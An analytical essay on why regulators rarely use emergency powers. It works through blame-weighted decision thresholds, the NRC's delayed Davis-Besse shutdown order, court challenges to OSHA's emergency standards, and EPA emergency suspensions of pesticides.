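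Brook infers that deterrence is probably too weak but accepts that the low numbers cannot prove it. Her caution is justified, because a successful enforcement pyramid would also produce many soft outcomes and few contested ones. Negotiated penalties are especially hard to interpret. A company that confesses to a cartel in the hope of a smaller fine presumably fears the full one, so some of these 271 cases may show that the threat was working. The sanctions are also mostly fines, so the study is evidence about threats in general more than about closures or break-ups.

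Brook's evidence on how authorities chose between tools is more damaging, because she found no consistent link between the seriousness of an offence and the response. In a working pyramid, a firm earns gentle treatment by co-operating, and serious or repeated offences lead to tougher steps. Before the reform, the Commission settled some price-fixing cases informally but punished firms in similar cases even after those firms had agreed to stop. In 2021 the British authority sent advisory letters in response to an allegation of price-fixing in supplies for disabled students. Firms can't easily learn the consequences of defiance if the response seems arbitrary.

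### Telling a deterrent from an empty threat

A power that firms fear and one that they don't can both go unused for decades, so the evidence has to come from how firms behave. If the threat is credible, for example, most firms should comply soon after a formal warning letter, before officials take the next step. The two American food companies apparently recalled their products after the FDA's formal letters, as this predicts, but the device maker took nine months to begin a recall. Braithwaite gives a worse example from the drug industry, where American prosecutors accepted promises of reform in place of heavier punishment and Pfizer went through "one failed Corporate Integrity Agreement after another".

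Compliance after a warning does not prove that the power caused it. When Braithwaite and the lawyer Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large companies that had been through scandals, most cared deeply about their reputation even where the publicity had not hurt profits. Separating concern for reputation from fear of the power would require comparing firms that received a threat with similar firms that received only publicity or advice. Regulators often publish too little to allow this comparison. The British competition authority sent 390 warning letters and 167 advisory letters between 2014 and 2021, but its public register gives little more than the type of agreement and the market.

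Occasional use is another sign, but only when compared with how often firms defy the regulator. If 200 firms openly refuse to comply and the agency closes five, it has acted on 2.5 percent of refusals, just enough to deter the company in the first example. If no firm ever refuses, the agency's threat can remain credible without any closures, but if 200 refuse and it closes none, the next firm has little reason to worry. Using the power feebly may be worse than not using it at all. Braithwaite argues that tax audits often backfire because determined cheats learn from them how much they can get away with.

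Researchers can also ask firms directly, but the answers vary widely. Companies' answers to a British survey implied that the authorities deterred 28 cartels for every one they detected, while answers to a Dutch survey implied five. Companies may have feared the British authorities more, or the surveys may have measured different things, since both asked people to estimate crimes that never happened. Questions about specific decisions, such as whether a company dropped a planned agreement after legal advice, would probably give more reliable answers.

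The most informative evidence would come from a change in the power itself. If a legislature repealed an unused power and firms then behaved worse than similar firms elsewhere, the power had probably been working. The first use of a power can also be informative, though less obviously. If other firms suddenly improve after a regulator first closes one, they probably had not believed the threat before, so the power had less effect than its supporters thought. If the other firms don't change their behavior, they may have believed the threat all along or may still not believe it.

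New information can confuse this test. Braithwaite recounts how an Australian consumer group challenged a tobacco industry advertisement that denied the dangers of passive smoking. A federal court ruled that the evidence of harm was clear, which he says no court anywhere had done before. Risk managers around the world then began advising restaurants and workplaces to ban smoking for fear of lawsuits. The bans may have spread because businesses feared being sued, or because the ruling persuaded them that smoke was harming their customers and staff. The first closure of a dangerous plant could have both effects if it alerted other companies to a hazard they had overlooked.

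## Why do officials hold back when the danger seems real?

Firms fear a strong power only if they expect officials to use it, yet officials often hesitate even when they think a danger is probably real. How likely a danger should be before officials act depends on how bad a needless order would be compared with failing to act on a real danger, and an official may judge those two outcomes very differently from the public.

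### How likely must the danger be?

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a needless order, and M the cost of a missed danger. If the official orders a stop, there is a 1 − p chance that the order was needless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If the official does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. An order is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

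p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that closing a safe plant would cost society $1 billion, and leaving a dangerous one open would cost $20 billion. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. A plant with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous should therefore close, even though nine out of ten such orders would turn out to be needless. (The formula assumes that closure removes the danger and costs society $1 billion only if the plant was safe. If closure costs that much either way, the threshold is F/M, which is exactly 5 percent.)

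Now suppose the official thinks only about blame. A needless closure would bring 8 units of blame from the company, its workers and local politicians. A disaster would bring 10 units, but it might happen years later under someone else, so the official sees only a 20 percent chance of being held responsible. That makes M equal to 2, and the threshold rises to 8/(8 + 2), or 80 percent.

This official will leave a plant open when the probability of danger is between 5 and 80 percent, even though society would be better off closing it. If the probability is 50 percent, doing nothing has an expected cost to society of $10 billion, compared with $0.5 billion for ordering the plant to close. But the official expects 4 units of blame for the order and only 1 for doing nothing. Most real officials also care about public safety, so their thresholds for closing a plant probably lie between 5 and 80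 percent.

The bias can also favor acting too readily. Just after a disaster, when legislators are demanding to know why nobody acted, an official might expect 1 unit of blame for a needless order and 49 for a missed danger. The threshold would then be 2 percent, and the official would close some plants that society would be better off leaving open.

### Why doing nothing attracts less blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. He was writing about politicians, but an appointed regulator has similar reasons for caution. An emergency order causes losses that people notice at once, such as idle workers and cancelled deliveries. The people it protects may never learn that they were in danger, so they are unlikely to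 thank the regulator.

American law adds to the imbalance. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Court reasoned that agencies must decide how to use limited resources, and that they usually coerce no one by declining to act. As a result, people exposed to a danger can seldom go to court over an agency's failure to act, while a company can challenge an order against it.

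For *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (2017), Nielson surveyed nine American agencies and interviewed officials at four. He found that their procedures for deciding not to enforce a rule varied widely. The FAA makes hundreds and sometimes thousands of these decisions formally each year, and has a public process for them. The bureau that regulates alcohol and tobacco makes dozens and publishes almost none, citing privacy. Inspectors may make countless such decisions informally every day. Very few of any agency's decisions end up in court.

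Many of the formal decisions are exemptions that firms requested, so the study is better evidence of how little scrutiny non-enforcement gets than of how officials behave in an emergency. Nielson also thinks declining to enforce a rule is often sensible. A school that bans knives, for example, need not punish a child who brings one to cut a birthday cake. He thinks non-enforcement is most open to abuse when an agency acts on its own initiative, under unclear standards and without public comment.

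### The Davis-Besse shutdown order

In late 2001 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came within days of ordering the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down. The NRC Inspector General's *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002) and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) later examined why it never issued the order.

The reactor's core sat in a pressurised steel vessel with a lid about six inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through the lid and held the rods that controlled the nuclear reaction. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators at four other reactors found cracks in their nozzles. At two of these, both in South Carolina, some cracks ran around the nozzle instead of along it. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure could force the nozzle out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. If the backup systems also failed, the core could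 melt.

On 3 August 2001, the NRC asked the operators of all 69 American reactors of this general type how they planned to inspect the nozzles. It wanted the 12 at greatest risk to inspect by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Inspecting meant shutting the reactor down, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, preferred to wait until it refuelled the plant at the end of March 2002. By mid-November, ten of the 12 had inspected or agreed to do so in time, and the NRC had given another an extra 19 days because it had been shut down for part of the year, so Davis-Besse was the only one still without an agreed date.

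The staff had good reason to suspect that the reactor's nozzles were cracked. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, the chance that the seventh did too was (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 88 percent. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking.

On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft shutdown order, with a memo calling it "unacceptable" to run the plant past 31 December without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no legal objection. On 21 November the order went to the NRC's commissioners, with notice that staff planned to wait at least five working days and then issue it.

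But around 27 November, a senior manager called the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company, told him about the order, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned. Until then, it would run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler to slow the cracking, limit maintenance on the backup safety systems, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling.

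Between 12 and 16 NRC staff discussed the offer on 28 November. When a manager asked whether to accept it, three people voted to issue the order instead. He then asked whether a nozzle was likely to break loose before 16 February, and everyone agreed it was not. The director accepted the offer the next day.

The plant shut down on 16 February 2002 as agreed, and the company found cracks in five nozzles. In early March it discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid beside one of them. Leaking cooling water, which contained boric acid, had eaten through the lid's carbon steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand that pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC didn't let the plant restart until March 2004, by which time the shutdown and repairs had cost FirstEnergy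 about $640 million.

### What made the order hard to issue

FirstEnergy made sure the NRC knew that an early shutdown would lose the company money, might affect winter electricity supplies in north-western Ohio, and would expose inspectors to extra radiation. An NRC engineer believed that only two sets of the inspection equipment existed in the country, so the plant might have to sit idle for weeks waiting for one. The NRC had also made reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" one of its performance goals. A senior official told the NRC's Inspector General that staff had considered how much FirstEnergy would lose if the plant shut down early and the inspection then found no cracks.

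Some staff worried about going to court. One senior official said litigation was such a burden that the agency tried to position itself for a "guaranteed win" and was reluctant to act in "gray" areas. Others worried about harm to reputations. An engineer said an order would give a plant operator a "black eye", and a manager thought it would weaken confidence in the whole industry.

The worry about going to court was unnecessary. FirstEnergy's president told investigators that, shortly before 21 November, he had promised the director that the plant would shut down by the end of the year if the NRC's technical staff were still unconvinced. The director confirmed that the company had offered to shut down without an order, so a telephone call would have been enough. The threat of an order had apparently worked already, but the NRC used it to negotiate a later shutdown date.

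Many staff also told investigators that they would not act without absolute proof that a plant was breaking the rules. The legal standard was much lower, since the NRC could act whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant was safe. GAO called this a "Catch-22", because the NRC could get that proof only by shutting the plant down to inspect it. In its 28 years the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, where it discovered control-room staff asleep and so could prove the problem while the plant was still running.

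The NRC also depended on the company for much of its information. FirstEnergy supplied the estimate of how likely a leak was to damage the core, as well as photographs of the lid from earlier inspections, which NRC staff found too poor to settle the matter. The NRC's own inspectors at the plant knew that boric acid and rust were clogging the air filters, but they did not realise what this meant. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected it less. A company official said he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would have assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting.

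Neither inquiry described any politician asking the NRC to spare the plant, whereas officials at 26 Australian agencies reported political interference. The hardest questions came from the commissioners' own technical assistants, who asked why the plant would be less safe on 5 January than on 31 December. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen 31 December for convenience. But any deadline for a slowly growing danger would be just as hard to defend, since one more week always adds only a little risk.

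### How dangerous the delay looked

NRC staff estimated the risk of waiting by multiplying the chance that a nozzle would break loose in a given year, about 1 in 50, by the chance that such an accident would damage the core, about 1 in 370. This put the chance of core damage at about 1 in 18,500 per year. Some of the staff relied heavily on this estimate, while one official said he had ignored it.

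| Estimate | Period | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| NRC's estimate of the added risk | One year | 1 in 18,500 |
| The same estimate for the delay | Seven weeks | 1 in 200,000 |
| Limit suggested by NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules | Temporary change | 1 in 2 million |
| NRC's preliminary estimate in 2004 | The year before the shutdown | 6 in 1,000 |

The seven-week figure was ten times the suggested limit in the NRC's guidance. (Scaling the yearly figure down to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000, which is further over the limit.) NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

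The decision rule partly supports their choice, if the estimate was right. Suppose, for illustration, that the early shutdown would have cost $30 million. With a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage, the order would have been worthwhile only if a damaged core cost more than $6 trillion. But if the yearly risk was 6 in 1,000, the chance over those seven weeks was about 1 in 1,300, and the break-even cost falls to roughly $39 billion. An accident that released a lot of radiation could cost that much, so whether to wait depended mainly on how good the estimate was.

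The estimate turned out to be poor. GAO's expert advisers found that it left out corrosion and did not account for uncertainty, which they thought large enough to make the result of questionable value. Long, an NRC risk analyst, was one of the three people who had voted for the order. Long's *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (2003) adds that the estimate covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles. It left out the other four because FirstEnergy had argued that nozzles near the centre of the lid could not break loose. The omitted nozzles included the one that had begun to crack around its circumference and the two beside which the lid had corroded.

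The NRC did its preliminary analysis (2004) with hindsight. It also included faults in the emergency pumps and drainage system that the company found later in 2002, although the damaged lid contributed the most risk. The result shows how far wrong the original figure could have been, though staff might not have been able to calculate 6 in 1,000 in 2001.

### The NRC's defence

In January 2003, the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied to the Inspector General on behalf of the whole Commission. His *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003) rejected the finding that a wish to spare FirstEnergy money had largely driven the delay. He wrote that safety came first and that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that waiting raised no significant safety concern. The NRC had always allowed plants to justify a later date, he said, staff had drafted the order only in case FirstEnergy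 failed to do so, and the cracks were within the range staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame people at the NRC for corrosion that none of them had known about.

The point about the cracks is good, because staff had judged that no nozzle would break loose and none did. The point about corrosion is weaker. Staff didn't know about the cavity, but the NRC had warned the industry about boric acid corrosion in 1988, and a 1994 internal memo had concluded that a cracked nozzle could corrode the lid. The NRC did not treat this as urgent because some analyses suggested that the corrosion would take at least six years to threaten the lid's strength.

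The claim of unanimity is also open to dispute. Long agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to break loose before 16 February, but he did not accept that there was no significant safety concern. He recalled that the managers at the meeting opposed the order, the technical reviewers supported it, and the managers outnumbered the reviewers. However, the three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection.

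Meserve said that an order accusing FirstEnergy of violating its licence would have required a known leak, but that the order staff were preparing did not, because it was based on risk. Yet the director told investigators that he had lacked a legal basis for the order even when he sent it to the commissioners. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered the director raising such doubts.

The records don't establish why the NRC waited. Nobody kept minutes of the 28 November meeting or a list of who attended, and the agency took a year to put its reasons in writing, a failure that Meserve acknowledged. GAO found nothing in the files to confirm or refute the claim about money. The interviews suggest that staff feared the consequences of a needless order, but staff may also have sincerely believed the delay was safe. GAO did not necessarily fault the decision, given what the NRC knew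 at the time, but it did not find the process credible.

GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient, but it has since adopted a procedure for urgent safety problems. It updated that procedure as *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020). An earlier version, *NRR Office Instruction LIC-504, Revision 4*, cites GAO's recommendations.

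### When waiting is the better choice

The threshold formula compares acting now with never acting, but officials can often wait and learn more. Suppose a plant has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test lasting one month will show for certain whether it is. As before, a needless permanent closure costs $1 billion and a disaster $20 billion. Pausing the plant for the month costs $50 million. Let h be the chance that a dangerous plant has its disaster during that month. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

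| Choice | Expected cost | If h is 1% | If h is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close permanently now | (1 − p) × F | 900 | 900 |
| Keep running during the test | p × h × M | 20 | 400 |
| Pause during the test | Cost of the pause | 50 | 50 |

The plant is well above the 5 percent threshold, yet closing it permanently is the worst choice in both cases. If a disaster during the month is very unlikely, the official should let the plant run until the results arrive. Once h exceeds 2.5 percent, a pause is better. A temporary order therefore needs much weaker evidence than a permanent one. But a small company might not survive even a month without income, and then the pause could do nearly as much harm as permanent closure.

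Waiting has this value only if officials will learn something that could change their decision. Between August and mid-November 2001, the NRC learned a good deal without closing Davis-Besse. Six of the high-risk plants reported their inspection results, and four had found small cracks running around their nozzles, none of them immediately dangerous. Waiting was reasonable while those results were coming in. After that, the most important missing fact was the condition of Davis-Besse's own lid, and nobody could check it properly while the reactor was running. The extra weeks saved FirstEnergy money and gave it time to obtain fuel and inspection equipment, but the NRC could learn little in that time about whether the plant was safe. Long pointed out that the agency was in effect demanding the results of an inspection to justify carrying it out.

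He also objected to judging the extra weeks on their own. The NRC had asked whether the added risk from 1 January to 16 February was small enough, leaving out the risk before 1 January. By his reckoning, the same method would not have justified even the 150 days between the August request and 31 December. Officials who assess each extension separately can keep finding a little more delay acceptable while the total risk grows.

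Delay is hardest to defend when the harm is irreversible. FirstEnergy could have recovered from losing a month of electricity sales, but nobody could have undone a meltdown. In Flint, some of the harm built up while the EPA held back, because residents could be drinking lead every day. At Davis-Besse, nothing would happen to the public until the lid suddenly gave way. In May 2004, the NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted 2 to 13 months past 16 February 2002, and warned that the figures were very uncertain. If the NRC had accepted FirstEnergy's original shutdown date and the lid had lasted only two months, the plant would have shut down about two weeks before the lid failed.

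## Do courts and procedures discourage emergency orders?

At Davis-Besse, NRC staff worried about a lawsuit that was never filed, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in most American workplaces, has often been sued over its emergency rules. Since 1970 it has been able to issue an *emergency temporary standard*, a rule that takes effect on publication without the usual notice and public comment. Such a rule covers whole industries rather than one firm. OSHA has issued 11, and employers, states or unions have challenged eight of them in court. After it issued one on asbestos in November 1983 and lost the resulting case, it did not issue another for almost 38 years. The dates only partly fit the obvious explanation, that the defeat deterred the agency.

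### Eleven emergency standards

OSHA can issue an emergency standard only if it finds that workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is "necessary" to protect them. Congress did not define "grave danger."

Each emergency standard also serves as a proposal for a permanent one, which the law requires OSHA to issue within six months. *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Szymendera, 2022), cites a GAO finding that OSHA's ordinary standards took an average of 93 months to issue between 1981 and 2010. Even after OSHA published a formal proposal, issuing the final standard took an average of 39 months. The statute is unclear about what happens if OSHA misses the six-month deadline.

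The report lists every emergency standard and what happened to it. A court that "stays" a rule suspends it while the case continues, and one that "vacates" a rule cancels it.

| Issued | Subject | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| December 1971 | Asbestos | No challenge |
| May 1973 | Organophosphorus pesticides | Vacated |
| May 1973 | Fourteen carcinogens | Upheld for 12, vacated for two |
| April 1974 | Vinyl chloride | No challenge |
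| June 1976 | Diving | Stayed |
| May 1977 | Benzene | Stayed |
| September 1977 | DBCP, a chemical that causes sterility | No challenge |
| January 1978 | Acrylonitrile | Court refused a stay |
| November 1983 | Asbestos | Stayed, then held invalid |
| June 2021 | Covid-19 in health care | Challenged, but OSHA withdrew most of it first |
| November 2021 | Covid-19 vaccination or testing | Stayed, reinstated, stayed again, then withdrawn |

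Published counts of OSHA's defeats differ, although they describe the same cases. Szymendera writes that courts fully stayed or vacated four standards and vacated part of a fifth. That count omits the final stay in January 2022, which is listed in Szymendera's table. Including it brings the total to five full defeats and one partial one. For the first nine standards, the legal commentary site Verdict (2021) counts two vacated and three stayed, which is correct if the carcinogens standard counts as vacated. The Supreme Court's *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022) says that six of the nine were challenged in court and only one of those, the acrylonitrile standard, survived in full.

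### The asbestos ruling

In November 1983 OSHA cut the permitted level of asbestos in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. An association of asbestos manufacturers sued. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the standard and then struck it down in *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (Jolly, 1984).

OSHA had estimated that six months at the lower limit would eventually save 210 lives. Excluding workers whose employers were already breaking the old limit reduced the estimate to 80. The court thought even 80 was too high. OSHA expected 57 of the 80 to be drywall construction workers, but its own data showed that about 75 percent of workers in that trade breathed air with only 0.2 fibres, well below the new limit. Excluding those workers reduced the 57 to about 14, and the total to about 40.

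The court left OSHA to decide how many deaths make a danger grave, and did not say that 40 were too few. It objected that the agency had relied on a number its evidence did not support. The estimate came from studies of long-term exposure, and applying them to six months, one-ninetieth of a 45-year working life, made it much less certain. OSHA argued for counting at least a year of benefits, because employers who had paid to comply would probably not go back to their old practices. The court called that speculation and counted six months.

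The court also found that the standard was not "necessary". Most employers would have complied by giving workers respirators, which existing rules already required in dusty conditions. OSHA's lawyer said the agency could not enforce those rules in construction without air measurements to prove they applied. The court replied that fear of losing an ordinary enforcement case "hardly justifies" using the agency's "most dramatic weapon".

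OSHA did defeat the manufacturers' argument that a danger it had known about for years could not be an emergency. The court accepted that past inaction could count as evidence against an emergency, but held that it was not conclusive, because treating it that way would only compound "the consequences of the Agency's failure to act". An agency that has neglected a danger can therefore still use its emergency power if it can explain the timing.

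The court suggested ordinary rulemaking instead, which OSHA's lawyer had said could take a year. OSHA issued the permanent standard in July 1986, according to Williams in *Building and Construction Trades Department, AFL-CIO*, 32 months after the emergency one. If each six months at the old limit caused 40 deaths, the wait caused about 210, or about 430 at OSHA's figure of 80. The ruling is probably responsible only for the deaths from the first six months, since the emergency standard might have lapsed before OSHA finished a permanent one. In 1988 another appeals court upheld OSHA's findings that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible, according to ELR's *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock* (1988).

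### The two pandemic standards

OSHA's first emergency standard since 1983 took effect in June 2021. It covered protective equipment, ventilation and distancing for health care workers. Unions challenged it, but no court blocked it. In December OSHA withdrew all but some record-keeping rules because six months had passed and it had no permanent standard ready.

The second was far broader. It required employers with at least 100 staff to ensure that each worker was either vaccinated against Covid-19 or took a weekly test and wore a mask. OSHA estimated that it covered 84 million people and would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Fifth Circuit stayed it on 6 November 2021, one day after publication. Another appeals court lifted the stay on 17 December, and the Supreme Court imposed a new one on 13 January 2022. OSHA withdrew the standard 12 days later.

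The Supreme Court held that Congress had authorized OSHA to regulate workplace dangers but had not clearly authorized it to regulate a disease that people also catch at home, at school and at sporting events. OSHA could still have written rules for laboratories that handle the virus, or for unusually crowded workplaces. The three dissenting justices compared the standard to OSHA's fire and sanitation rules, which also deal with dangers that exist outside work. The majority did not decide whether the danger was grave or the standard necessary.

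The majority also noted that OSHA had never adopted a broad public health rule of this kind in its half century of existence, and called this a "telling indication" that the agency lacked the authority. The Court was objecting to a new type of rule, not to the small number of emergency standards. Even so, the ruling gives agencies a reason to worry about unused powers, because a court may take long disuse as a sign that a power is narrow.

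Delay can also weaken the case for an emergency order. Before the Supreme Court ruled, Verdict argued that OSHA's delay undermined its claim of necessity, since the agency could have begun ordinary rulemaking almost a year earlier. An agency that spends more months gathering evidence can better defend its order on the facts, but has a harder time showing that the situation is an emergency.

### Did the asbestos defeat cause the gap?

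The best direct evidence that the law held OSHA back concerns diacetyl, a butter flavouring for microwave popcorn that researchers had linked to a serious lung disease. In 2006 two unions asked for an emergency standard. OSHA later told GAO that it might have been able to show grave danger, but that it would have had more trouble showing the standard was "necessary" because food companies were already reducing or removing the chemical. OSHA had failed the same test in 1984. But if the companies were removing the danger, there was also less need for an order.

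Earlier court defeats, however, had not stopped OSHA from issuing new standards. A court vacated the farm pesticide standard in January 1974, and OSHA issued the vinyl chloride standard that April. It issued the benzene standard after losing in court over its diving standard, and two more within nine months of benzene.

The slowdown also began before the asbestos ruling. OSHA issued eight emergency standards between December 1971 and January 1978, then only one in almost six years. In 1980 the Supreme Court held in a case about benzene that OSHA must find a workplace unsafe before setting any standard. New statutes added steps to rulemaking at about the same time. The five early emergency standards that survived, wholly or in part, all led to permanent ones within a year. By the 1980s OSHA could no longer realistically produce a permanent standard that quickly, and an emergency standard had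 become a great deal of work for a rule that might expire after six months.

A change of administration cannot explain the whole gap. President Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, issued the asbestos standard in 1983, and the gap continued under presidents of both parties. Politics does seem to have affected how the gap ended. During 2020 Virginia, Michigan, Oregon and California all issued emergency workplace rules on Covid-19, while OSHA issued none. OSHA issued its health care standard five months after President Biden replaced President Trump, although the statute and the asbestos precedent had not changed. The arrival of vaccines does not explain the delay, because masks, distancing and ventilation were already available in 2020.

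Staff shortages are a weaker explanation on their own, because OSHA still issued at least 59 significant standards between 1981 and 2010. They could still have contributed by slowing permanent rules, which would have made the six-month deadline harder to meet. A shortage of new hazards might explain some of the decline, since OSHA spent its first decade catching up on chemicals that had been in use for years, but diacetyl was a newly recognised danger, and the asbestos ruling expressly allowed emergency action on old ones.

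The asbestos defeat therefore probably prolonged the gap rather than starting it. The growing burden of making any rule fits the timing better, and courts were partly responsible for that too.

### Emergency suspension of pesticides

The EPA's power over pesticides has a similar history. In August 2024 the agency suspended DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers used mainly on crops such as broccoli and onions. The EPA (2024) called it the first action of its type in almost 40 years. The previous one, in October 1986, was against another weedkiller, dinoseb, according to a note by the law firm Crowell, *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*.

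Cancelling a pesticide's registration can take years if the maker objects. The EPA can suspend sales in the meantime if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning the risks of continued use during the cancellation process would probably outweigh the benefits. The maker can normally insist on a hearing before a suspension begins, but in an emergency the agency can suspend first. The DCPA order, published in the Federal Register (2024), draws on a court ruling that allowed this where serious harm is substantially likely within the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. The order stays in force during any hearing but expires unless the EPA gives notice of cancellation within 90 days.

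The evidence on DCPA came from a study of pregnant rats. A dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day disturbed thyroid hormones in the fetuses, while ten times that dose did not affect the mothers' thyroids. Some workers handling the chemical received up to an estimated 2.42 milligrams. In humans, such hormone changes before birth can permanently impair brain development, and a pregnant worker would have no symptoms to warn her.

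In 2013 the EPA demanded more than 20 studies from DCPA's maker, AMVAC, including that one, which was due by January 2016. In April 2022 the agency began proceedings to suspend DCPA only because data were missing, a step it describes as "very rarely used". The study arrived four months later, more than six and a half years late. The EPA published its risk assessment in May 2023 and issued the emergency order almost 15 months after that. Fear of judges can't explain much of the delay before 2022, because a suspension for missing data did not require the agency to prove any danger. The Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group quoted in the Sierra Club's *EPA Issues Rare Emergency Ban on Weed-Killing Pesticide*, puts the total delay at nearly three decades, counting from when the EPA first knew of possible harm.

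AMVAC had stopped selling DCPA in April 2024, but farmers still had stocks and the EPA could not enforce a voluntary promise. Three weeks after the order, the EPA (2024) announced that it would take public comments on a voluntary cancellation and then make it final.

The dinoseb order had gone much less smoothly. The EPA acted on evidence that the chemical could cause birth defects and make men sterile. Four makers asked for a hearing and then withdrew their requests. Six months after the order, farmers in the Pacific Northwest sued, saying they had no substitute and stood to lose $39.2 million of crops that year. A district judge let them use dinoseb under 12 conditions, including a ban on women under 45 taking any part in applying it. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit held that farmers could bring such a case even though the makers had given up theirs. It also faulted the EPA for overlooking economic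 effects that were small nationally but severe in one region. The EPA cancelled dinoseb's registrations that June anyway, and the same court later upheld the cancellation.

Unions representing farmworkers warned that the ruling would "inhibit the Agency from using its emergency powers at all". The Department of Justice's reply, *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Love*, called this speculative but conceded that the decision might sometimes have "a chilling effect". Both sides had a stake in the question, since the unions wanted the Supreme Court to take the case and the government was arguing that it need not. There was no emergency suspension for the next 35 years, which fits the unions' prediction. But makers can also withdraw a pesticide under pressure, as AMVAC did in stages, which makes an order unnecessary.

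### Agencies that must go to court first

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household goods such as toys and appliances, has no comparable power to act first. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, it has to sue in a federal district court and show that a product poses an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury. The judge can then order a seizure, a recall or refunds. The Commission can also order some recalls itself, but only after a hearing.

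| | OSHA emergency standard | EPA emergency suspension | Consumer product suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Agency | Agency | Judge |
| Who has to sue | Opponents of the rule | Opponents of the order | Agency |
| While the case continues | Rule applies unless a court stays it | Product is off the market unless a court stays the order | Product stays on sale unless the judge intervenes |
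| What the court asks | Does substantial evidence support the rule? | Was the order arbitrary or the procedure unlawful? | Has the agency proved the danger? |

These procedures decide who bears the losses while a case is pending. Suppose that keeping a product off the market costs $2 million a month, that the product would do $10 million of harm a month if it were dangerous, and that the case lasts three months. If the agency can act first, the company and its customers lose $6 million whether or not the product is safe. If the agency has to wait for a judge, people exposed to the product lose $30 million if it is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. Acting first therefore has the lower expected loss when the chance of danger exceeds 20 percent.

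The difference between the systems can be smaller in practice. The vaccine standard took effect without a judge's permission, but a court stopped it the next day. A suit can also produce quick results if the parties have already settled. In December 1987 the government sued distributors of all-terrain vehicles on the Commission's behalf and, the same day, filed an agreement under which the companies would stop selling three-wheeled models. The parties had negotiated the agreement before the suit, while the vehicles were still on sale.

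### The case for strict review

An emergency rule skips the public comment that would normally expose its mistakes, so a court may be the first outsider to check the evidence. That check was valuable in the asbestos case. OSHA first gave the court only the seven expert reviews it said it had relied on, and the judges asked for the less favourable ones after the manufacturers revealed they existed. The court's scrutiny also cut the estimated benefit in half. Similarly, the court that vacated the 1973 farm pesticide standard found no conclusive evidence that workers were in danger of grave illness, according to ELR's *Florida Peach Growers Ass'n v. Department of Labor* (1974). Strict review can also leave most of a rule in place, as it did with the carcinogens standard, which survived for 12 of its 14 chemicals.

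The court may still have stopped a worthwhile asbestos standard because OSHA defended it badly. OSHA put the average cost at $708 per worker over six months. For the roughly 375,000 workers it counted, that comes to about $266 million, or $3.3 million per life if the standard saved 80 people and $6.6 million if it saved 40. The court did not find that cost unreasonable for relieving a truly grave danger.

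An agency can also learn from defeat to prepare better orders. In 1986 the EPA suspended dinoseb with little information about the farmers who depended on it. Before suspending DCPA, it consulted the Department of Agriculture and assessed the effects crop by crop. It acknowledged that California growers of leeks and green onions would have few alternatives, and explained why the risk to unborn children still outweighed the growers' losses. Courts and farmers should find an order like that easier to accept, and AMVAC gave up its registrations within weeks. But the company had already stopped selling the product, so its decision is only weak evidence that careful preparation increased trust in the order.

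Strict court review also does far more to prevent needless orders than to prevent missed dangers. The asbestos manufacturers were in court within two weeks of OSHA's announcement, but the unions that wanted protection from diacetyl could only petition the agency, which has no legal duty to reply.

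## Why are large firms so rarely broken up or stripped of their licences?

In October 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks in the United States, closed the First National Bank of Lindsay, in Oklahoma, after finding false records, signs of fraud and depleted capital. American Banker reported that the bank's only office reopened on 21 October as a branch of another bank. That month TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the country, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, but the OCC let it keep its licence.

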